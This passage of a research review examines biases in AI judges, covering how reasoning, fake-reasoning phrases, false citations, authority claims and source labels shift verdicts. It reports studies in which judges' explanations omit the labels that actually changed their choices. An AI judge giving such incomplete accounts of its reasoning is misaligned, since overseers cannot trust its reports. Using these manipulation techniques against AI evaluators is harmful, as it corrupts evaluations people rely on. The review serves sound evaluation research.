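| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 19.6 | 0.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 12.9 | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 15.1 | 49.0% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 26.0 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 11.3 | 2.3% |

d1-ultra almost always resisted the manipulation but lost nearly 20 points to elaborate wrong answers, while Jev did better on elaboration and much worse on manipulation. A test with one cue therefore says little about how a fast judge will handle another. Five of the 14 decision models resisted manipulation about as well as the judges that wrote their verdicts, so the weakness doesn't come from giving a verdict in one pass. A language model of Kev-4B's size, also without reasoning, did worse than any of them, with 77% of its correct verdicts reversed.

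A reference answer helped more than the choice of model. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem once and asked the decision models whether each response agreed with that solution. Eleven of the 14 models then got 90% to 93% of JudgeBench pairs right, about as many as GPT-5.6 did when it reasoned about the pairs itself. Jev's loss to elaborate wrong answers fell from 12.9 points to 0.1.

GPT-5.6 had already done the difficult part, so the decision models weren't examining the arguments more closely. Still, the result fits the unimodel's suggestion that easy-to-use evidence can displace a cue even when the cue stays visible. The reference works only where a question has one correct answer. On tasks with precise instructions that many different responses could satisfy, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with the reference, compared with 50% with a checklist.

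Long inputs are a separate difficulty. On 243 pairs with contexts of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Jev was right 70.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 was more accurate by 10.5 points without reasoning and 11.9 points with it, so reasoning accounts for little of the gap. Opus, which did reason, was only about one point ahead of Jev. A developer whose judge misses errors in long documents may gain more by selecting the relevant passages than by paying for more reasoning.

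### What reasoning adds to accuracy

Comparing a model with and without reasoning shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than comparing two different models. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 84.4% to 93.1%. The accuracy of the small language model that took 117 seconds per verdict rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6's without reasoning.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with three small Qwen 3 models. The models judged pairs from RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning problems. The table shows the smallest and largest models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

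| Pairs | 0.6B, no reasoning | 0.6B, reasoning | 4B, no reasoning | 4B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 64% | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Harder chat | 45% | 47% | 60% | 79% |
| Safety | 48% | 48% | 84% | 88% |
| Reasoning problems | 52% | 70% | 77% | 96% |

On the harder chat pairs, reasoning added 19 points for the larger model and two for the smaller one, which stayed below chance. This resembles the claim in both theories that extra time helps people only if they know enough to use it. But the smallest model gained a lot on reasoning problems, so how much reasoning helps depends on the task as well as the model.

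Reasoning multiplied the largest model's computation by 1.5 to 2.5. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt multiplied it by seven to nine but raised average accuracy by less than half as many points as reasoning did. A written rubric beat reasoning on safety, where the judge has to apply a policy that the rubric states.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines how much reasoning a verdict needs. The study had seven language models reason about multiple-choice questions and cut their reasoning off at various lengths. Jev then read roughly the last 1,000 tokens and chose an answer. If a model had finished within the budget, the study used the model's own answer instead of Jev's.

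| Reasoning budget in tokens | Accuracy when Jev answers | Accuracy when the reasoning model has to answer | Cost with Jev, as a share of full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68.0% | 53.4% | 2% |
| 500 | 73.9% | 65.5% | 19% |
| 1,500 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 84% |

The average was 76.9% when the models could finish reasoning, so most of the benefit came early. Results varied widely between subjects. With no reasoning to read, Jev answered 88.6% of questions correctly on one medical benchmark and 32.2% on a harder one. With a limit of 1,500 tokens of reasoning, those figures rose to 95.0% and 49.9%.

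These tests included no misleading cue, and Jev was choosing between options, not arguments. The unfinished reasoning may also have stated an answer that Jev could adopt. The experiment shows that a fast model can make good use of partial reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice when that reasoning was wrong.

### Whether reasoning weakens cues

A judge can become more accurate but still follow cues as much as before on the pairs it finds difficult, so Jayarao and colleagues also measured how consistent the largest model's verdicts were when a cue changed. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to an author such as ChatGPT or a human expert, had another model lengthen the worse answer, and added an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter.

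| Change | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% | 7.9 |
| Claim about the majority | 86.6% | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| Author's identity | 91.2% | 93.2% | 2.0 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% | 4.6 |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 9.6 |

Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more robust to all of these biases. But without reasoning, the model changed about 11% of its verdicts when it read the irrelevant sentence about the animal shelter. This may mean that many of its verdicts were close to a coin toss, so almost any change could flip them. Part of the gain may therefore come from reasoning leaving fewer verdicts that close.

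Reasoning improved consistency by about as much for the majority claim as for the irrelevant sentence, and by less for the author's identity. On the harder chat pairs, naming the author actually changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without. The gain for length looks larger, but it comes only from the harder chat and reasoning pairs, where the gain for the irrelevant sentence averaged 8.6 points. Order is the cue for which reasoning most clearly did something extra. (The shelter sentence praises the assistant's dedication, so it may be a weak cue in its own right and not a perfect control.)

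In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Seven models answered 30 short management scenarios covering six well-known human biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail meant to be irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number that might pull an estimate towards it. The bias score was the average shift in answers between versions, as a fraction of the answer scale.

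On average, the shift was 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in related models that didn't reason, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The models that didn't reason typically shifted by about a quarter of the scale, so reasoning is unlikely to reduce the shift much in these scenarios. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned more.

Kraishan also counted the tokens each model actually used and compared them with the ceiling he had requested.

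| Model | Ceiling of 0 | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length whether the reasoning limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and two of the models reasoned even when the limit was zero. A researcher who recorded only the limits would have concluded that an eightfold increase in reasoning made no difference, when the amount of reasoning had barely changed.

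Asking the models to restate the numbers in the scenario reduced the effect of the arbitrary number on all five relevant items. Kraishan contrasts this with extra reasoning, which failed to reduce the effect. But the reduction from restating was 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = .057).

### Tasks, models or measures

The two studies used different tasks, models and measures.

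| | Jayarao and colleagues | Kraishan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose the better of two answers | Choose a point on a scale in a management scenario |
| Correct answer | Yes | No |
| Models | Three sizes of Qwen 3 (one in the bias tests) | Seven models from four families |
| Change in reasoning | On or off in the same model | On or off in two families, related models in the others, plus several ceilings |
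| Measure | How often the verdict stays the same | How far the answer moves |

The models probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning also made much larger judges more consistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9.7% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning, but at most 2.6% of verdicts from judges that reasoned.

The task seems to matter more. When one answer is correct, reasoning can find out why, and that reason then outweighs a cue. In a scenario about how much to budget for a project, reasoning may find nothing decisive. This is close to the HSM's distinction between clear and unclear arguments, although neither study varied how clear the arguments were.

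Kraishan's score counts any shift as bias, including shifts in the opposite direction from people's. The largest came from the loss-aversion scenarios, where the models leaned towards the option with the highest expected value. If those scenarios gave the models a sound reason to change their answers, the score counted justified changes as bias.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to settling the matter because it tests judges on both kinds of task and compares reasoning models with closely related models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model related to DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b is one derived from Llama 3.3. The researchers falsely claimed that most people, or an authority, supported the wrong answer. For the majority claim, the table shows the average fall in accuracy across four sets of human preferences, and for the authority claim,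 the average across four sets of factual questions.

| Judge | Reasons before answering | Points lost to majority claim, preferences | Points lost to authority claim, facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Wang and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims, but their own figures don't support this. Each reasoning model lost less accuracy overall than its non-reasoning counterpart, and the same was true in seven of the eight individual comparisons. Wang and colleagues also describe a preference for whichever answer comes later as notable in reasoning models, but DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had a stronger one than DeepSeek-R1. When the better answer came second, accuracy on preferences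 was on average 35 points higher for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 points higher for DeepSeek-R1.

For the authority claim, reasoning apparently helped in the DeepSeek pair and hurt in the Llama pair. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason beforehand, resisted both claims better than any of the others. The choice of model mattered more here than whether it reasoned.

These numbers are rough, since R1-70b's accuracy on the mathematics questions without any cue was 37% in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment. On one preference set, false authority seemed to raise the judges' average accuracy by eight points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompted a closer check, but the judges' average accuracy on that set without a cue was lower than in the majority experiment.

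Some cues still have large effects on judges that reason. Subramanian used a published set of altered answers and found that adding fake citations to the worse answer changed roughly 30% of verdicts for each of the four judges that write out their verdicts, including Opus with reasoning. Kev-4B, the small decision model, changed its verdict less often. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone, most of the four judges' verdicts reversed. Opus reversed 58% of its verdicts on the sad versions, although two models that checked the rewrites had found the substance of most rewrites unchanged. The judges' instructions put correctness first, although an angry tone could fairly count against an answer's helpfulness.

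### When reasoning changes which cue works

Halimeh and colleagues had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. In some versions, the store had preselected one product. In others, it labeled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each model ran with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, for a total of 21,600 choices.

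| Store | Chose the target product, no reasoning | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product selected in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of the preselection and slightly strengthened the effect of the label. Halimeh and colleagues describe this as redirecting influence instead of reducing it. They predicted this pattern because they class the preselection as a nudge that works automatically and the label as one that works through reflection.

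The HSM would class the customer satisfaction label as a heuristic cue because it reports other people's opinion, like the poll about the exam plan, so more scrutiny would normally reduce its influence. But customer satisfaction is also relevant to someone choosing between two similar cartons of milk, so a model that reasons and then follows the label may be using the best information it has. The experiment had no correct choice and didn't vary how trustworthy the label was, so it can't show whether the model used evidence better or became more susceptible to a cue.

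The averages also combine models that responded differently to reasoning. High reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, about chance level. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised acceptance of the labelled product from 91% to 99%. Several larger models followed the label almost every time even without reasoning, which left little room for an increase. Halimeh and colleagues treat the link with model size as exploratory.

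In AI judging, the preselected product is more like the order of two answers, and the satisfaction label is more like a claim that other raters preferred one. Reasoning could reduce the judge's position bias while increasing its attention to the other raters' votes. Hiding those votes until the judge has given its verdict would prevent this without requiring the judge to discount them.

### Text that only looks like reasoning

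A judge that has learned from reasoning text might also respond to its style. Wang and colleagues report that putting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models more likely to choose the second. An overlapping group tested 17 models in a follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They inserted similar phrases between the answers, or added a false explanation after them in favour of the wrong one.

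The short phrases reduced accuracy by as much as 10 to 15 points on preference data and by about 2 to 9 points on factual questions. Accuracy on preference data fell from 79% to 65% for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. Overall, the reasoning models changed their verdicts more often than the other models.

In these tests, however, the wrong answer always came second. The phrases therefore moved verdicts towards the second answer, which may have nothing to do with a preference for reasoning. A reader who sees "However, on the second thought" between two answers could reasonably take the second as a correction. If the correct answer had come second, the same phrase might have raised accuracy. Testing both orders, and comparing the phrase with an unrelated one of the same length, would separate these explanations.

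The tests with false explanations don't have this problem, because Wang and colleagues randomised the order. Reasoning models resisted the false explanations better on factual questions, while non-reasoning models resisted them better on preferences. This is similar to the difference in how people respond to clear and unclear arguments, since a false explanation is easier to reject when the judge can work out the right answer.

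But the most damaging false explanation was the one that looked least like careful reasoning, a brief statement endorsing the wrong answer. In one example, it claimed that most experts agreed with that answer. On preference data, reasoning models kept 40% of their verdicts when they read such a statement and 60% when they read a longer passage that imitated reflection. The brief statement can work as a source cue, so its effect doesn't show that the appearance of reasoning persuades.

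Asking the judge to reflect on its verdict gave inconsistent results. In their earlier study, Wang, Lou and their co-authors found that reflection was particularly effective for reasoning models, reducing bias by up to 10% on preference data. In the study of fake reasoning, it sometimes lowered those models' accuracy on preference data by 8%. A judge that has accepted a false explanation may repeat it when asked to think again, so reflection probably helps most when the judge also receives new information, such as a reference answer or the source of a citation.

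## Source labels in AI verdicts and the reasons AI judges give

In two recent studies, source labels often changed AI judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations seldom mentioned the labels. These results suggest that a developer who suspects a judge of favouring answers labelled as an expert's would miss most of this bias by reading only the judge's explanations.

### The label-swap test

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave an AI judge a question, two answers and a sentence about where each answer came from, such as a human expert for the first and an unknown source for the second. They recorded the verdict, then swapped the source labels and asked again. The answers and their order stayed the same, so a judge that ignored the labels should have made the same choice both times.

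The study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The judges were GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some labels gave a date (1950 or 2025) as well as a kind of author. All the labels were invented.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on six judges, none of them a current frontier model, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

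Both papers report a verdict shift rate. They define it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but calculate it as the difference in how often the judge chooses the first answer under the two label orders. These invented counts for 100 pairs show how the two measures differ.

| What the judge chooses | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| The first answer both times | 40 |
| The second answer both times | 35 |
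| Whichever answer has the expert label | 20 |
| Whichever answer has the unknown label | 5 |

The judge changed 25 of 100 verdicts, so the rate as defined is 25%. It chose the first answer 60 times when that answer had the expert label and 45 times when it had the unknown label, so the rate as calculated is 15 points. The calculated rate measures how strongly the judge prefers a label, but it understates how many verdicts changed because changes in opposite directions cancel out. It could be zero even if many verdicts changed.

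The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label. *The Silent Judge* counts only explanations that give the label as a reason for the verdict. If 6 of the 200 explanations in the example mentioned the label, the rate would be 3%. A perfectly candid judge would score about 25% rather than 100%, because the label changed its verdict on only 25 pairs, which account for 50 of the 200 explanations.

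### Which labels the judges preferred

The table gives the calculated shifts from *The Silent Judge*, in points towards the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
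| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude from these results that judges rank experts first, then humans, then language models, then unknown sources. The ranking of experts above humans depends on one judge and one dataset, and on comparing each label with "unknown" instead of comparing the two directly. The ranking of language models above unknown sources is also uncertain, because with 100 pairs a shift of five points or less can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however the individual verdicts were distributed.

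The later study found much larger shifts in some judges. On stories, Gemma 3 27B favoured the human label over the language-model label by 45 points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the 2025 label by 71, and Qwen3-235B favoured an educated author by 74. Judges also tended to favour older authors, but the effects of gender and ethnicity were small and inconsistent in direction. Most of GPT-4o's figures for author and date labels are identical in the two papers, which share three authors, so they probably don't come from independent tests.

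### Factual explanations and stories

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the labels shifted verdicts by about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual explanations, averaged over all labels and judges. Choosing the better of two stories is often harder than choosing the better of two explanations, so the larger shift on stories seems to support the HSM, in which a cue can bias a judge more when the arguments are unclear.

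The individual labels don't all fit that account, as four of the six judges show.

| Judge | Human over language model, explanations | Human over language model, stories | 2025 over 1950, explanations | 2025 over 1950, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 25 | 32 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 | 11 | 37 | 14 |

The human label mattered more for stories, while the date label mattered more for explanations. Gemma also shifted more on explanations when the label was a date, leaving Claude 3 Haiku as the only exception among the six models. If ambiguity alone accounted for the labels' effects, both labels should have mattered more for stories.

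A simpler possibility is that judges give a label more weight when it seems relevant. For example, a 1950 date may matter more for a scientific explanation, which may well be out of date, than for a story. That would fit the unimodel, which emphasises how relevant a piece of information seems to the judge.

The factual pairs may not have been very clear-cut either, since each contained two people's explanations of the same thing and both could have been correct. Neither study measured how close the pairs were without labels, so the stories may simply have included more near-ties.

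Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, provide better evidence about difficulty because they compared easy and hard questions of the same kind. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a sentence saying that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. They then looked at English questions that a model had answered correctly without that sentence. The model switched to the named option 6.6% of the time when the other three models had also been right, and 27.8% of the time (95% interval 14% to 42%) when all three had been wrong.

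This fits the heuristic-systematic model, but correct answers to hard questions are more likely to be lucky guesses, which a model might change anyway. The researchers included an irrelevant sentence as a control but didn't report how often it led models to switch to the same wrong option.

### What the judges' explanations leave out

The judges in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned a label in their explanations. GPT-4o's 30-point preference for recent explanations means at least 30 of its 100 verdicts changed, so a judge that reported its reasons accurately would have mentioned the date in roughly 30% or more of its explanations.

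The later study found some exceptions, with acknowledgment rates averaging 10% on factual explanations and 2% on stories. Most came from Gemma and Qwen, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their verdicts on factual explanations. Both still favoured the recent label, by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the cue didn't stop them from following it.

They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their explanations, although their net shifts were zero and three points. Whether a judge mentions a label may not show whether it relied on that label.

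The prompt helps explain this omission. The judge had to choose first and then briefly explain "why this response is better", wording that encouraged it to discuss the answer's quality. Because a language model writes in order, these explanations came after the verdicts and could justify them but couldn't have helped produce them.

A judge may not mention a cue even when it reasons before giving its verdict. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines reasoning that never mentioned a misleading cue but ended at the answer the cue favoured. The probability of that answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the cue offered misleading evidence, and about 72% of the way through when the cue only suggested an answer. The study had no matching reasoning without a cue, so the later rise may partly reflect how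 models normally settle on an answer.

### Why people's reasons have the same problem

According to the HSM, people can use a rule such as "experts are usually right" without noticing, in which case they can't report it even if they are honest. In Wu's experiment, paid participants explained why they had chosen an answer they had actually rejected, often without noticing anything odd. Thought-listing in the persuasion experiments has a similar weakness.

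An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. A rater biased by an expert label may truthfully say that the expert's answer seemed clearer, without knowing why it did. An AI judge's explanation could be incomplete in the same way. The acknowledgment rate can't distinguish this from an invented reason, because the judge doesn't mention the label in either case. Asking the judge to rate each answer's clarity under both labels, before it chooses, would help tell them apart.

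*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests self-explanations more directly. It holds a model's answer fixed and changes which option a supposed expert recommended, to see whether the explanation changes. But this also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so the explanation might change because of the disagreement.

Explanations can also change for uninteresting reasons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that five small open models rewrote their explanations substantially when labels changed, even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distances between explanations were about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 means that two texts have no measured similarity. It's hard to see why two explanations of the same verdict would score above 0.5, so I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the effect.

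Their attempt to reduce the influence of labels is more useful. They had the judge take notes on both texts, supported by quotations, and then score the texts using only those notes. When the researchers gave false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using this procedure changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict directly.

Telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did little to reduce the effect of revealing the source, and it made judges more responsive to a confident tone. If a judge mistakes confidence for fluency or accuracy, a confident tone can influence the verdict in more ways when the judge has a checklist that includes them.

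Most of these tests compared two paraphrases by the same model, and judges that took notes first usually declared a tie even without labels. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but it doesn't show that note-taking helps a judge find the better of two different answers. The researchers also report no confidence intervals.

Swapping the labels is therefore a better check for developers than reading the judge's explanations. It needs only one extra verdict per pair, and it can reveal a label's influence even when the explanations don't mention it.

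### When a label is evidence

Marioriyad and colleagues say that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote an answer and when. That standard is reasonable for judging which story is better written, but too strict for a technical claim that the judge can't check. If real specialists are usually right about which medicines are safe together, a specialist's name is evidence about the answer. The invented labels carried no such information, but the prompt didn't tell the judges that.

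Ravikiran and Vohra's results allow a rough estimate of when following an expert would help. With the irrelevant sentence, the models were right 49.9% of the time. They were right 84.9% of the time if the supposed expert chose the correct option and 30.0% of the time if the expert chose a wrong one. If the expert is right with probability p, accuracy is therefore:

0.849p + 0.300(1 − p)

This is above 49.9% whenever p is above about 36%, which a real subject expert should usually manage. Real experts' mistakes may be more tempting than the randomly chosen wrong options, which would raise the threshold. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also reports that models followed human experts more than they followed friends or other models, which helped when the experts were right and hurt when they were wrong.

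A judge should at least respond to how reliable a source is said to be. Ravikiran and Vohra showed the models a wrong answer and told them its source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
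| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen resembles the unmotivated students who ignored the size of the poll about exams. GPT-5.4 was right only 46% of the time without a cue, so if it treated the claim of 90% reliability as true, it should probably have deferred more often. Its low rate of following wrong suggestions makes it look robust, but isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

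Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give an exact rule for when changing an answer improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right at first with probability a, abandons a share h of its right answers and corrects a share b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)b − ah

Revision improves a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it abandons. For example, a model that starts with 900 right answers out of 1,000 and abandons 5% of them loses 45. To improve its accuracy, it has to correct more than 45 of its 100 wrong answers, so it must be over nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

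The test used 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A second assistant, described as a specialist, then contradicted the model without giving a reason. Accuracy fell in all five models in the main experiment, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

But the specialist always disagreed with the model, so it was right only when the model had been wrong. If the model's initial accuracy was 90%, the specialist was right 10% of the time. These losses show that the models abandoned answers the evidence supported, but not that a model should ignore a real specialist.

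The specialist label had a fairly small effect of its own and caused only some of the losses. Measured against disagreement from an anonymous assistant, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. A cleaner test used the same short argument and changed only the description of its source. In that test, the specialist label made three models reverse their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. In four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

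### A full test of the theory

A full test would have to vary the correctness of the argument, the source label and the reasoning budget together, and none of the studies above does this.

Two related studies do not show whether reasoning changes how source labels affect accuracy. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models, including reasoning models, with right and wrong suggestions attributed to people at four levels of expertise. With a small DeepSeek-R1 model, a physician's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy on medical questions by 35.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a first-year student's. The paper concludes that reasoning models remain susceptible despite their long reasoning, but it took the models' answers directly from their scores for each option, without letting them write anything, so they had no chance to reason. Jayarao and colleagues turned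 reasoning on and off, but their test of author labels measured whether verdicts stayed the same, not how the labels affected accuracy.

In the closest study, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. For each person, every comment carried the same label (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

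Fallacious comments labeled "human" or "human with AI assistance" got an average rating of about 3.4 out of 5. Those with other labels or no label averaged between 2.4 and 2.6. Sound comments averaged 3.8, with little difference between labels. People who saw the two more-trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner.

Nahar and colleagues use the HSM to suggest that the labels led people to rely on a cue and examine the logic less. That explanation fits the result, though people may also have finished sooner because they noticed fewer faults. People were as confident in their ratings under these labels as under the others.

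The three models rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones, and the labels had no reliable effect on that difference. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning didn't change the pattern, but the labels had hardly any effect to begin with, so reasoning couldn't have reduced it much. The prompts also didn't set a measured reasoning budget.

Different tasks may explain why labels did not affect the models' ratings in Nahar and colleagues' study but did affect verdicts in the label-swap studies. A slight bias toward human authors might not change a model's rating of one comment on a five-point scale, but it could decide a close choice between two answers. Nahar and colleagues also used newer models and had no expert label.

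A full test could use pairs of answers in which only one is correct. Researchers would put the expert label on the correct answer, the wrong one or neither, and run the judge with several reasoning budgets. They would also have to count the tokens the judge used, since Kraishan found that some models leave much of a larger budget unused.

The results would need careful reading, because a label's effect on accuracy can shrink even if the judge gives the label as much weight as before. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict equal the weight of the arguments plus or minus the weight of the label. The weights in this table are invented.

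| Judge | Weight of arguments | Weight of label | Accuracy, label on correct answer | Accuracy, label on wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Reasoning strengthens the arguments | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Reasoning also weakens the label | 3 | 0.5 | 97% | 92% |

The label's effect on accuracy falls from 38 points to 10 in the second row, even though the judge gives the label the same weight. Both rows with reasoning fit Petty and Cacioppo's claim that cues become relatively less important, but only the last row would show that reasoning makes the judge give the label less weight. If moving the label changed about 15% of the verdicts at each budget, it would take roughly 900 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a 10-point effect from a 5-point one.

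In some trials, the researchers should also tell the judge that they assigned the labels at random. A judge that understands this has no good reason to follow a label, so any remaining effect of the labels would be an error.
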